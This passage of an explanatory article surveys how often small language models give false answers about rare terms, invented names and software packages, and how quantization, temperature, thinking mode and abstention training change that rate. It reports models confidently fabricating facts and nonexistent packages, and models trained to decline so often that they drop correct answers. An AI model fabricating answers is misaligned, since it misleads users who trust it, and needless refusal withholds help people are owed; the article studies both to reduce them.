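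Abbreviations cause errors because many phrases fit the same few letters. In *Evaluating and Improving ChatGPT-Based Expansion of Abbreviations* (2024), ChatGPT expanded "se" in a computer program as "searchEngine" when it stood for "ScriptingEnvironment". It also expanded "wt" as "waterTemperature", but gave the correct "waitTime" after the researchers changed the prompt. They concluded that the surrounding code could help in such cases. A user who types only an abbreviation into a laptop model gives it no such context.

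Technical terms often have different senses in different fields. The closest documented case of a mix-up comes from *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), a study of AI-written code. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 230 billion parameters, recommended the Python package pywfm for reading oscilloscope waveform files. The package exists, but it is for factorization machines, a machine learning method. The model's claim was false, whereas a description of factorization machines would have been true but about the wrong subject.

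Finally, a model can identify the right thing and get its details wrong. In some answers that Dasu and colleagues checked by hand, models used real software packages but called functions those packages don't have, such as "Jose.JWS.sign" in the package jose. A definition can likewise explain a theorem correctly but credit the wrong mathematician or give a faulty formula. These errors may be especially hard to notice because the part the reader can judge is correct.

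### Tests with invented terms

An invented term has no correct definition, so any answer that treats it as real is false, and a grader doesn't need a reference to check it. Bang and colleagues used 8,000 mixed names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and 1,950 made-up businesses, events and products. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 invented terms and names and kept only those that never occur in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. The table shows how often models treated invented terms as real in each test. The last two columns cover questions about meaning, asked of about 1,000 items each:

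| Model | Species and medicines (Bang and colleagues) | Businesses, events, products (Bang and colleagues) | Medical, scientific and legal terms (Jung and Gonen) | Events, works and places (Jung and Gonen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 26% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59% | 21% | 28% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 66% | 19% | – | – |
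| Gemini 2.5 Pro (hosted) | – | – | 35% | 29% |

A model's acceptance rate can vary greatly between tests. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 64% of Bang and colleagues' mixed species and medicine names but only 11% of Jung and Gonen's invented terms. One likely reason is that Bang and colleagues state in their questions what kind of thing the name refers to, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica". This strengthens the presupposition that the thing exists and shows the model what sort of description to write. Jung and Gonen also graded leniently, counting an answer as an abstention if the model guessed from the parts of the term with enough caution or suggested a similar real term.

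Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3 models gave a meaning to 23% of the invented terms at 1.7 billion parameters, 9% at both 4 and 8 billion, and 14% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, the share rose from 26% at 8 billion to 51% at 70 billion. Differences between model families were much greater, and Gemma 3 12B gave a meaning to 87% of the terms.

Specialized models are no less likely to accept invented terms as a group. Averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place, Gemma 3 4B accepted 90% of invented medical terms, and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, accepted 47%. But BioMistral 7B, a medical version of Mistral, accepted 76%, compared with 67% for its base model. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, accepted 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its base model.

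A low rate can simply mean that a model often declines to answer. Llama 3.1 8B had the best results of the small models on Bang and colleagues' invented names, but it declined 83% of their questions about real facts from Wikipedia. For a reader looking up rare words, it would be safer than Mistral 7B but would often give no answer.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to test. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented terms had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare terms and 0.32 with those on common terms. Rates that tend to rise and fall together aren't necessarily equal, so a model can decline most invented terms and still guess about real ones. Qwen3 4B explained only 9% of the invented terms, but a later release of the same size guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer, probably because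 familiar names in those questions made it less likely to refuse.

Even an abstention can contain false statements. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen3 8B replied that there seemed to be no such event. It then described a 2017 train derailment in Atlanta that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions from various models and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them.

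### The wrong subject or the wrong details

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often a model fails to recognize a subject and how often it gets the details wrong. The program picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

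Software first checks whether the model declined. If not, it compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to shared words. An answer that falls below a threshold counts as being about the wrong subject. For the remaining answers, two language models check whether each of the three facts appears correctly. This gives two rates:

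wrong-subject rate = answers about the wrong subject / all answers except abstentions

wrong-detail rate = incorrect facts / facts checked

The researchers tested 25 models on 10 sets of 150 questions. The wrong-subject rate fell by more than three quarters, from an average of 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% for the larger proprietary models. The wrong-detail rate fell by about half, from 51.5% to about 27%.

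The second drop probably understates the difference in knowledge, because the software checks details only when a model has recognized the subject, and the subjects a small model recognizes are likely to be the better-known ones. When the smaller models answer, they recognize the subject about 45% of the time and then get about 48% of the details right. Multiplying these average rates gives a rough estimate that 22% of the requested details are correct, compared with 64% for the larger models.

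Results for individual models show the effect of guessing:

| Model | Declined | Wrong subject | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 10% | 8% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of all their replies. But Gemma described the wrong subject in 58.7% of its replies, compared with 30% for Llama, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

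These rates only approximate how often the models make false statements. The subject check agreed with human judges 79% of the time and the detail check 88%. A fact also counts as incorrect if the answer leaves it out, even though the answer is then incomplete rather than false. Still, the change in the type of error is too large to come from grading mistakes alone. A small model's answer may be about something else entirely, while a large model's answer more often describes the right subject with a mistake in it. Among the larger models' answers that passed the subject check, about 40% had exactly one of the three facts wrong.

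### Plausible names and impossible requests

Requests for code can also test how models handle invented terms, because programmers rely on thousands of named software packages. Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of data exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package or feature that doesn't exist. One asked about "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, responded with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models in the study responded to this request as if the package existed.

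The table shows how often models went along with each kind of request instead of pointing out the problem. The last column is a subset of the one before it, limited to invented npm packages and packages for the programming language Rust:

| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible invented names | npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
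| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Increasing model size helped much less with invented names than with impossible tasks. A well-known impossibility appears in many textbooks and lectures, so a larger model is more likely to have stored it. One theorem also rules out every request that contradicts it, however the request is worded. But the fact that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist is not written down anywhere. To reject the name, a model would have to know the real packages well enough to notice that this one is missing. This is Guo and Li's membership-testing problem, which takes memory for every item. Even a model that remembered all its training text perfectly couldn't be sure, because someone could have published the package afterwards.

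Other results from the study fit this explanation. The models fabricated content for 94% of invented npm packages but only 14% of misspelled real names, where the resemblance to a real name could expose the mistake. They also accepted only 33% of invented Java features. Anyone can add a package to npm, but much of what Java programmers use is in well-documented standard libraries, so an invented Java name may be easier to recognize.

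Age or quantization may account for some of the difference between model sizes. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, and all the models up to 32 billion parameters ran at 4 bits, while the larger ones ran at full precision. Within one family, gpt-oss, the models with 20 and 120 billion parameters accepted plausible invented names almost equally often (79% and 80%).

Two thirds of the fabricated answers contained no warning that they might be wrong. Models fabricated answers to 64% of requests phrased as a routine job, such as writing an example for internal documentation, but to only 43% or 44% of those phrased as a question from a learner or a casual asker. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this difference may be due to the requests themselves.

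### Tests with real words

No published test seems to measure how often models with fewer than 10 billion parameters define ordinary English words correctly. The closest tests use larger models or unusually difficult words.

Ide and colleagues tested dictionary definitions directly, using 250 Japanese words. A professional lexicographer reviewed the reference definitions, and GPT-5.5 graded the models' answers against them. In the table, precision is the share of a model's definitions that match a sense in the reference, and recall is the share of reference senses that the model covered. The second figure in each cell is for prompts that included five sample entries:

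| Source of definitions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits | 82.7% / 87.5% | 86.4% / 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | 85.0% / 87.4% | 98.6% / 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (hosted) | 90.5% / 92.1% | 95.5% / 93.5% |
| Wiktionary | 72.3% | 94.8% |

Qwen3.6-27B, which a good laptop can run, came close to GPT-5.5 in precision. It missed far more senses, so a reader might get a correct definition but not the one they needed. A definition that doesn't match the reference isn't necessarily false. Wiktionary, for example, probably scores low because it lists old or rare senses that were deliberately left out of the reference.

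The words in this test were also fairly common, each appearing at least three times per million words in a large collection of Japanese writing. People often use dictionaries to look up rarer words.

Kim and colleagues' Korean words come closer to that situation, and their study includes small models. Each model had to define a word in one sentence, first with no context and then with a sentence in which someone had used it. These are the percentages of correct definitions for words that predate the end of a model's training text or, if the developer doesn't give that date, its release:

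| Model | Word alone | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.7% | 31.7% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 22.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) | 57.5% | 70.0% |

A definition counted as correct only if it fully matched the reference, and abstentions counted as wrong, so the figures measure how many words the models could define, not how often they invented a meaning. EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, correctly defined more than three times as many words as Qwen3.5 9B, despite being slightly smaller. But LG's later EXAONE 4.0 32B correctly defined only 1.2% of the words without context.

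One sentence of context raised Qwen3.5 9B's score almost fivefold. Much of that gain must come from working out the meaning from the sentence, which a model can do without having stored the word. But for words that appeared after its release, it defined none correctly without a sentence and only 9.4% with one.

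## What changes the error rate besides the number of parameters?

Training a model to decline to answer can change its error rate more than any setting a user controls. Between two releases of one laptop model, the share of hard questions answered wrongly fell from 86% to 33%, while the share answered correctly barely rose. Quantizing a model to 8 bits removes almost none of its knowledge, but quantizing to 4 bits removes some, especially in the smallest models. A low temperature, which makes word choice less random, prevents some mistakes but can't add facts the model lacks. Thinking mode and instructions to admit ignorance are less dependable, and both have been associated with worse results in some small models.

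### Eight bits and four bits

A parameter stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, and one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. Quantization software typically divides the parameters into blocks, finds the range of each block and rounds every parameter to the nearest available value in that range. If the parameters in one block run from −0.30 to 0.30, 16 evenly spaced values are 0.04 apart, so a parameter of 0.117 becomes 0.10. With 256 values the spacing is about 0.0024, and the same parameter becomes 0.1165.

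The rounding errors add noise to everything the model calculates. The model should still recall strongly stored facts, but it may lose weakly stored ones, for the same reason that interference between facts affects the rare ones first.

Allen-Zhu and Li quantized the models they had trained on invented biographies. At 8 bits, the models kept their capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when they were full. At 4 bits, the capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model with 4 billion parameters would drop from 1 GB of knowledge to 0.35 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantization package, applied after training, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may need quantization during training.

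Ordinary models seem to lose less accuracy when quantized. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on simple facts, such as who a person's father is or which continent a landmark is on. The 8-bit versions did about as well as the originals. All three 4-bit methods lowered accuracy in all three models, and the 7B Qwen model lost more than the 14B one. The losses tended to be worst on the kinds of fact that the original model had not fully learned, which suggests that models lose weakly learned facts first.

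Wang and colleagues also asked questions that combine two facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Quantization reduced success on the first fact, the director's name, by as much as 30%, but success on the second by only about 4% on average. Results varied a good deal between methods, and a quantized model occasionally did better than the original. Overall, they call the loss modest, but they didn't test anything below 4 bits.

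Quantization may increase errors more in very small models. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invent the names of software packages when they write code. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4. On one set of programming problems, the rate for a model with half a billion parameters rose from 54% to 99%. The test covered only code, and the model was already unreliable at full precision. But naming a real package depends on remembering that it exists, so the result is a reason to be cautious about 4-bit copies of the smallest models.

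Many people nevertheless download 4-bit versions. For example, *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF* is a download page from Liquid AI, a company that makes models for phones and laptops. The page's commands for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, fetch a version labelled Q4_K_M. This popular format stores most parameters in 4 bits and keeps some parts of the model more precise. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Allen-Zhu and Li tested it, so their figures are only a guide to how much it loses.

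### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 8?

Someone with 8 GB to spare for parameters can fill it with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits or 16 billion at 4 bits. The two kinds of evidence about size and knowledge point in opposite directions here. The third column below uses Allen-Zhu and Li's capacities, and the last uses the line from Bojie Li's factual questions, before any loss from quantization:

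| Parameters | Bits each | Knowledge capacity | Expected accuracy before quantization loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 1 GB | 34% |
| 8 billion | 8 | 2 GB | 39% |
| 16 billion | 4 | 1.4 GB | 43% |

The 8-bit model has the higher capacity, because halving the bits from 8 to 4 cuts each parameter's capacity by nearly two thirds. But that comparison assumes models filled to capacity with equally well-learned facts. Real models store much less than they could, so they can lose more precision before they lose facts.

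Doubling the parameters raises expected accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the larger model is still more accurate if 4-bit storage lowers its accuracy by less than that. Wang and colleagues describe modest losses, which makes this likely for models with 7 billion parameters or more, though not certain for every model and method. At 1 or 2 billion parameters, the 8-bit copy is the safer download, and the choice seldom arises because that copy needs only 1 or 2 GB, which nearly any laptop can hold.

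Moving from 8 bits per weight to 4, or from 8 billion parameters to 16 billion, changes accuracy by only a few percentage points. A difference that small won't turn a model that gets 70% of expert questions wrong into a dependable reference.

### Thinking before answering

Thinking mode helps small models with mathematics and logic, where each step follows from the last. A model can't deduce a founding year or the meaning of a rare word, so reasoning can help with these only if it happens to make the model recall a fact it has stored.

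Reasoning before answering can also introduce errors. If a model's reasoning about "snath" includes the guess that the word sounds nautical, the model becomes more likely to answer that a snath is a sailors' knot. Chakrabarti measured the same snowballing within long answers, but many apps hide the reasoning, so the reader may never see the first mistake.

In the clearest controlled comparison, Smith and colleagues' test on scholarly references, thinking helped Qwen3 8B but made the 14B and 32B versions worse. On AA-Omniscience, the thinking version of a model small enough for a phone also scored lower than the version that answers directly. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking had a net score of −83, while *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* gives −75 for the direct version. A net score of −83 means the model answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly and at most 8.5% correctly.

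The second comparison is less controlled than the first because Liquid AI trained the two versions separately, so the 8-point gap may come from the training rather than the reasoning. The two results show that a user can't assume reasoning will improve factual accuracy just because it improves arithmetic, though they don't show that it always hurts. With a small model, the direct answer may be just as good and will arrive sooner.

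### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how far the software favors the likeliest tokens when it picks the next one. If *p*ᵢ is the model's own probability for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the software draws from

new probability of token *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As *T* approaches 0, the likeliest token wins every time. In the scythe example, the model gave "knot" a probability of 0.12, "fish" 0.10, "tool" 0.09 and "handle" 0.02. Considering only those four words, their shares change as follows:

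| Next word | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| knot | 36% | 44% | 82% |
| fish | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| tool | 27% | 25% | 5% |
| handle | 6% | 1% | almost 0% |

A low temperature makes this model more consistently wrong, because it removes the small chance of producing "handle" by luck. A low temperature helps when the model has half learned the fact. If "handle" had a probability of 50%, "knot" 30% and "fish" 20%, a temperature of 0.1 would raise "handle" to more than 99%.

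Lowering the temperature can also increase errors, because a correct definition can begin in several ways. Suppose "wooden", "long" and "curved" all lead to a correct description of a snath and have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 15%, while "knot" leads to a wrong one and has 25%. At *T* = 1, the model begins a correct definition 55% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always starts with "knot", because no single correct opening is as likely.

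Cases like that are probably less common than ones where the best-known answer has the highest probability, so a low temperature is still sensible for looking up facts. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, for example, recommends 0.1 for that model. A higher temperature adds variety, which helps with creative writing but not with finding a date of birth.

### Telling the model to admit ignorance

The cheapest remedy would be to add "say 'I don't know' if you are not sure" to every question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, tried prompts of this kind on Llama 3 8B. Their prompts also regulated the format of the answer and let the model object that a question was invalid. These are the results without retrieval, from 100 questions per row:

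| Questions | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Plain | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| Films | With instructions | 26% | 41% | 33% | 39% |
| Finance | Plain | 31% | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Finance | With instructions | 10% | 41% | 49% | 20% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The overall score printed for films with instructions doesn't match the other numbers in its row, so one of them may be a misprint.)

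The instructions reduced wrong answers, especially about finance, but they also removed so many right ones that the remaining answers were less likely to be right. Declining 49% of the finance questions at random would have left about 16% right and 35% wrong, which is better on both counts than the result with the instructions. Random refusals would also have done better on films.

One explanation is that the extra text disturbed the model's answers as well as making it decline. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was highly sensitive to the prompt's format. With 100 questions per row, each figure could easily be off by 10 points. Llama 3 8B is also an old model, and newer models follow instructions much better, but Qwen3.5 4B still guessed on AA-Omniscience when instructed to decline if unsure.

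An instruction to refuse when unsure works only as well as the model can recognize its unreliable answers and withhold them. A refusal is therefore useful information, but the user can't assume that the model was sure whenever it answers.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to decline questions. They replaced most of the answers in the training examples with "i don't know" and kept the originals for certain types of question, such as comparisons, yes-or-no questions and questions with a false premise. This approach did well in a competition that penalized wrong answers, and it won the category for false premises. But the examples taught the model to decline based on the type of question, regardless of whether it knew the answer. A model trained this way could refuse to give the capital of France and still guess at an obscure yes-or-no question.

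### How to reward "I don't know"

To learn which questions to decline, a model needs training examples that reflect what it does and doesn't know. Several recent methods do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *TIAR* (2026), scoring answers only as right or wrong encourages models to guess. Kalai and colleagues found the same flaw in benchmarks.

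Liquid AI used a different reward for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, released in May 2026. The model has 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active at each step, and runs in under 6 GB of memory. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes a stage of reinforcement learning on a wide range of factual questions, with a reward based on "avg@k", the average result over *k* attempts at the same question. The aim was to have the model abstain where its knowledge is unreliable and otherwise keep answering.

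The announcement doesn't give the formula or the value of *k*. In a simple version, the model would answer each question eight times. If it answered "What is a scythe?" correctly seven times, the program would reward correct answers to that question and penalize refusals. If it answered "What is a snath?" correctly only once, the program would reward "I don't know". The program can estimate how reliably the model recalls a fact from the variation in its answers, without examining the model's internals.

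The average matters, because small models are lucky now and then. *REIN* (2026) describes a related method that counts a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of its attempts is right. Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

1 − 0.85⁸ = 73%

A rule of that kind would usually treat the question as known and discourage a refusal, even though the model gets it wrong 85% of the time. Averaging the eight attempts would normally give an accuracy near 15% and mark the question as one to decline. The looser rule has the advantage of protecting facts the model has stored but doesn't reliably recall.

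Training of this kind can also make a model refuse every question. If wrong answers lose points, a model that is usually wrong scores better by declining everything than by answering everything, so it may settle on refusing before it learns which questions it can answer. Many methods train a model by comparing several attempts at the same question, which teaches it nothing when every attempt is a refusal. The full title of *Abstention as an Action* (2026) warns that the option to abstain can "kill" the learning signal in this way. *KARL* (2026) splits training into two stages to avoid an early collapse into refusal, one to explore what the model knows and another to adjust when it abstains. The danger is probably greatest for small models, because they give the most wrong answers.

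### Fewer wrong answers from the same knowledge

LFM2.5-8B-A1B replaced LFM2-8B-A1B, a model of the same size from October 2025. On AA-Omniscience its hallucination rate fell from 92.5% to 36.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 7.33% to 8.67%. These figures give the following wrong-answer shares:

before: 0.925 × (1 − 0.0733) = 85.8%

after: 0.365 × (1 − 0.0867) = 33.4%

Not counting partly correct answers, the older model attempted 93.1% of the questions (7.3% correct + 85.8% wrong), and 92% of those attempts were wrong (85.8/93.1). The newer model attempted 42.0% (8.7% + 33.4%), and 79% of those attempts were wrong (33.4/42.0).

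Out of 1,000 hard questions, someone using the newer model would get 524 fewer wrong answers and 13 more right ones. That is a huge improvement, but when the model answers a hard question, it is still wrong about four times in five. Getting an answer is somewhat better evidence than before that the answer is correct, but it isn't proof. By the earlier test, the newer model is better than no model if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. The limit used to be less than a tenth.

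LFM2.5-8B-A1B is at least partly able to decline the questions it would have got wrong. If the older model had declined at random until it attempted only 42% of the questions, it would have got about 3.3% of them right, not 8.7%.

Liquid AI credits the reward with the lower hallucination rate, but it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed, because the new release was also pretrained on 38 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion and always reasons before it answers. The extra pretraining might have raised accuracy by more than 1.3 points if the abstention stage hadn't suppressed some right answers. Only a comparison of the same model just before and just after that stage could settle this, and the announcement compares whole releases.

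Users still get made-up answers on everyday subjects. Soon after the release, phil111 complained in *This Model Has Virtually No Broad Knowledge* that the model made up everything about the Canadian sitcom *Corner Gas* and seemed to have no knowledge of the British sitcom *Black Books*. Others replied that it was built to operate tools, not to answer trivia. These are one user's impressions, not a measurement, but people are more likely to look up a television series than a Privy Council case.

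### Measurements that disagree

All these figures are Liquid AI's own. For Qwen3.5 4B, the company reports an accuracy of 17.2% and a net score of −51.5, while Artificial Analysis reports 12.8% and −57. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference. Liquid AI's later pages use only the benchmark's public questions, and this one probably does too.

A larger discrepancy appears between two of the company's own pages. Both Liquid AI's page for LFM2.5-2.6B and Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) give results on the public questions:

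| Model | Accuracy, LFM2.5-2.6B page | Hallucination rate, LFM2.5-2.6B page | Accuracy, LFM3 post | Hallucination rate, LFM3 post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.1% | 41% | 8.8% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 17.6% | 87% | 15.7% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8.3% | 63% | 9.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.3% | 91% | 13.2% | 47% |

The rates for Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 9B are about half as high on one page as on the other, with no explanation on either page. The most likely cause is a difference in settings, such as thinking mode or the wording of the prompt. If so, settings can have as large an effect as abstention training on how often some models guess, and a published hallucination rate may not apply to a model under its owner's settings.

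The two models also differed greatly in how many right answers they lost by guessing less. In the LFM3 post's figures, Qwen3.5 9B went from attempting 93% of the questions to 54%, and its right answers fell almost in proportion. The share of its attempts that were right only rose from 23% to 24%, about what it would have been if the model had declined questions at random. Gemma 4 E4B lost no right answers, and the share of its attempts that were right more than doubled, from 13% to 28%.

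### Later models, and the right answers they give up

The LFM3 post, from October 2026, introduces a model that declines far more often than its predecessors. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and fits in about 1 GB at 4 bits. These are its results beside those of some rivals, with the last three columns calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right when it answers |
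|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 86% | 52% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 9.1% | 14% | 77% | 39% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.8% | 25% | 65% | 28% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.8% | 42% | 49% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 15.7% | 73% | 12% | 18% |

LFM3-1.7B gives fewer than a sixth as many wrong answers as LFM2.5-2.6B, and its share of right answers is less than two percentage points lower. Some of that drop must come from its smaller size, so declining to answer so often probably lost it few right answers. LFM3-1.7B is among the first models for a phone whose answers to expert questions are right about as often as wrong, though it attempts only about one such question in seven.

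Qwen3.5 4B gives more than twice as many right answers as LFM3-1.7B, but it also gives nearly eight extra wrong answers for each extra right one. A reader who can check every answer might accept that, though LFM3-1.7B is the better choice for anyone who can't.

Other experiments confirm that models can lose right answers when they learn to decline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for "I don't know" and found that larger rewards reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy. A moderate reward cut errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Small models have fewer right answers to lose, and they may also be worse at judging which answers to keep. For example, Becker and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen3 4B removed most of its unsupported claims but also half of its supported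 ones.

A larger model from the same company doesn't necessarily guess less, either. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) reports a net score of −24.9 for a 24-billion-parameter model, almost the same as LFM2.5-8B-A1B's. None of the five post-training stages it lists is devoted to abstention. On the same page, Gemma 4 26B A4B, with 26 billion parameters, scores −59, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion, scores −4. Models of that size differ much less in how many facts they store, so most of the gap must come from how often they guess.

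Liquid AI recommends retrieval or web search for knowledge-heavy work with its 24B model and advises against using LFM2.5-2.6B for such work.

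## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal a wrong answer?

A model's uncertainty can reveal some of its wrong answers. A model that lacks a fact often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, and this disagreement is one of the best warning signs available offline. But small models also give some wrong answers consistently and assign them a high probability. Repeated sampling cannot distinguish these errors from correct answers, and the other signals detect them only moderately well.

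Five kinds of signal are available on a user's own machine:

| Signal | What it requires | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Software that displays them | None |
| Stated confidence | Only a chat window | One short reply |
| Asking whether the answer is true | Software that displays token probabilities | One token |
| Repeated sampling | A temperature well above zero and a way to compare meanings | About ten more answers |
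| Probe of internal activations | Access to the model's internal numbers and a trained classifier | Very little after training |

Researchers usually score uncertainty signals by AUROC, the probability that a signal gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

### Token probabilities

The software computes token probabilities anyway, so using them as a warning costs nothing, though many chat apps hide them. A common summary for an answer of *n* tokens is the geometric mean:

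mean probability = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

In a full sentence, this average can be high even when the model is uncertain about an important word. "A snath is a type of knot used by sailors to secure a sail" has about 15 tokens. In the earlier example, "type" had a probability of 0.35 and "knot" 0.12. If the other 13 tokens are certain, the mean is (0.35 × 0.12)^(1/15), or 81%. The 12% for "knot" is a much better warning, but the user has to know which word to look at. Answers of one or two words mostly avoid this problem.

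A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked the base and chat versions of five models 22,267 trivia and encyclopedia questions. These are the results for the three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. "Confident" means a mean probability of at least 95%, and the percentages are calculated from the published counts:

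| Model | Confident and wrong | Right when confident | Right otherwise | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 97 | 96% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 1,366 | 75% | 31% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 50 | 97% | 41% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 8B, chat | 1,768 | 74% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 38 | 97% | 52% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 596 | 89% | 31% | 0.26 |

The base models are fairly well calibrated, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining predicts. Post-training greatly increases the number of confident errors, and people who look things up nearly always use the post-trained chat version. A 95% probability displayed by that version does not mean a 95% chance of being right, but its probabilities still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A confident answer from Qwen3 8B is right about three times in four, and any other answer about one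 time in five.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The paper's main comparison gives a factor of 35 for Qwen3 8B, while a second experiment on the same questions gives a factor of 10. Part of the increase comes from the chat format, since the chat models made only 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both got the same plain prompts.

Huang and colleagues largely blame preference training, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and rewards it for widening the gap between their probabilities. The reward keeps growing with the gap, so training keeps widening it even if the model has stored neither fact. When they capped the gap, Mistral 7B made 35% fewer confident errors after eight passes over the training data than it did without the cap, but only 2.4% fewer after a single pass. Only someone who trains the model can apply this remedy.

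*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports that token probabilities carry no information in models with a billion parameters or fewer. The models gave nearly every token a probability above 99.9%, whether the answer was right or wrong. That finding is doubtful. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B chose option D with apparent certainty, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 99.9%, the chance of getting any other letter in five samples would be under 0.5%. The recorded probabilities were probably not the ones the model was sampling from.

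### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest check is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply is also predicted text, so a stated "95%" may not match the probabilities behind the original answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that self-reported certainty is often unreliable.

Asking a model to reconsider can do more harm than good. Huang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on 4,422 questions, 324 of which it had answered confidently and wrongly. Asking it in a second turn to re-evaluate its answer removed 16 of those errors, but the model also abandoned 19% of its correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 98% of its correct answers. A system prompt telling Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty removed 18 confident errors but also 35% of its correct answers. If a model abandons its answer when asked "Are you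 sure?", that is therefore poor evidence that the answer was wrong.

In a more careful version, called P(True), the user gives the model the question and its own proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The measure of confidence is the probability of the token "A", not the letter the model prints. If "A" has a probability of 55% and "B" 45%, the model will usually print "A", but the 55% indicates serious doubt.

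P(True) detects wrong answers better than chance, but not very well. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured an average AUROC of 0.70 on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also showed the model ten sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, which a person at a laptop would rarely do. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it is probably least useful for the smallest models.

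### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method measures how much the meaning of an answer changes when the model answers the same question again. It is meant to catch what they call confabulations, which are false answers that depend on chance. When they asked one model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

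The algorithm has four steps:

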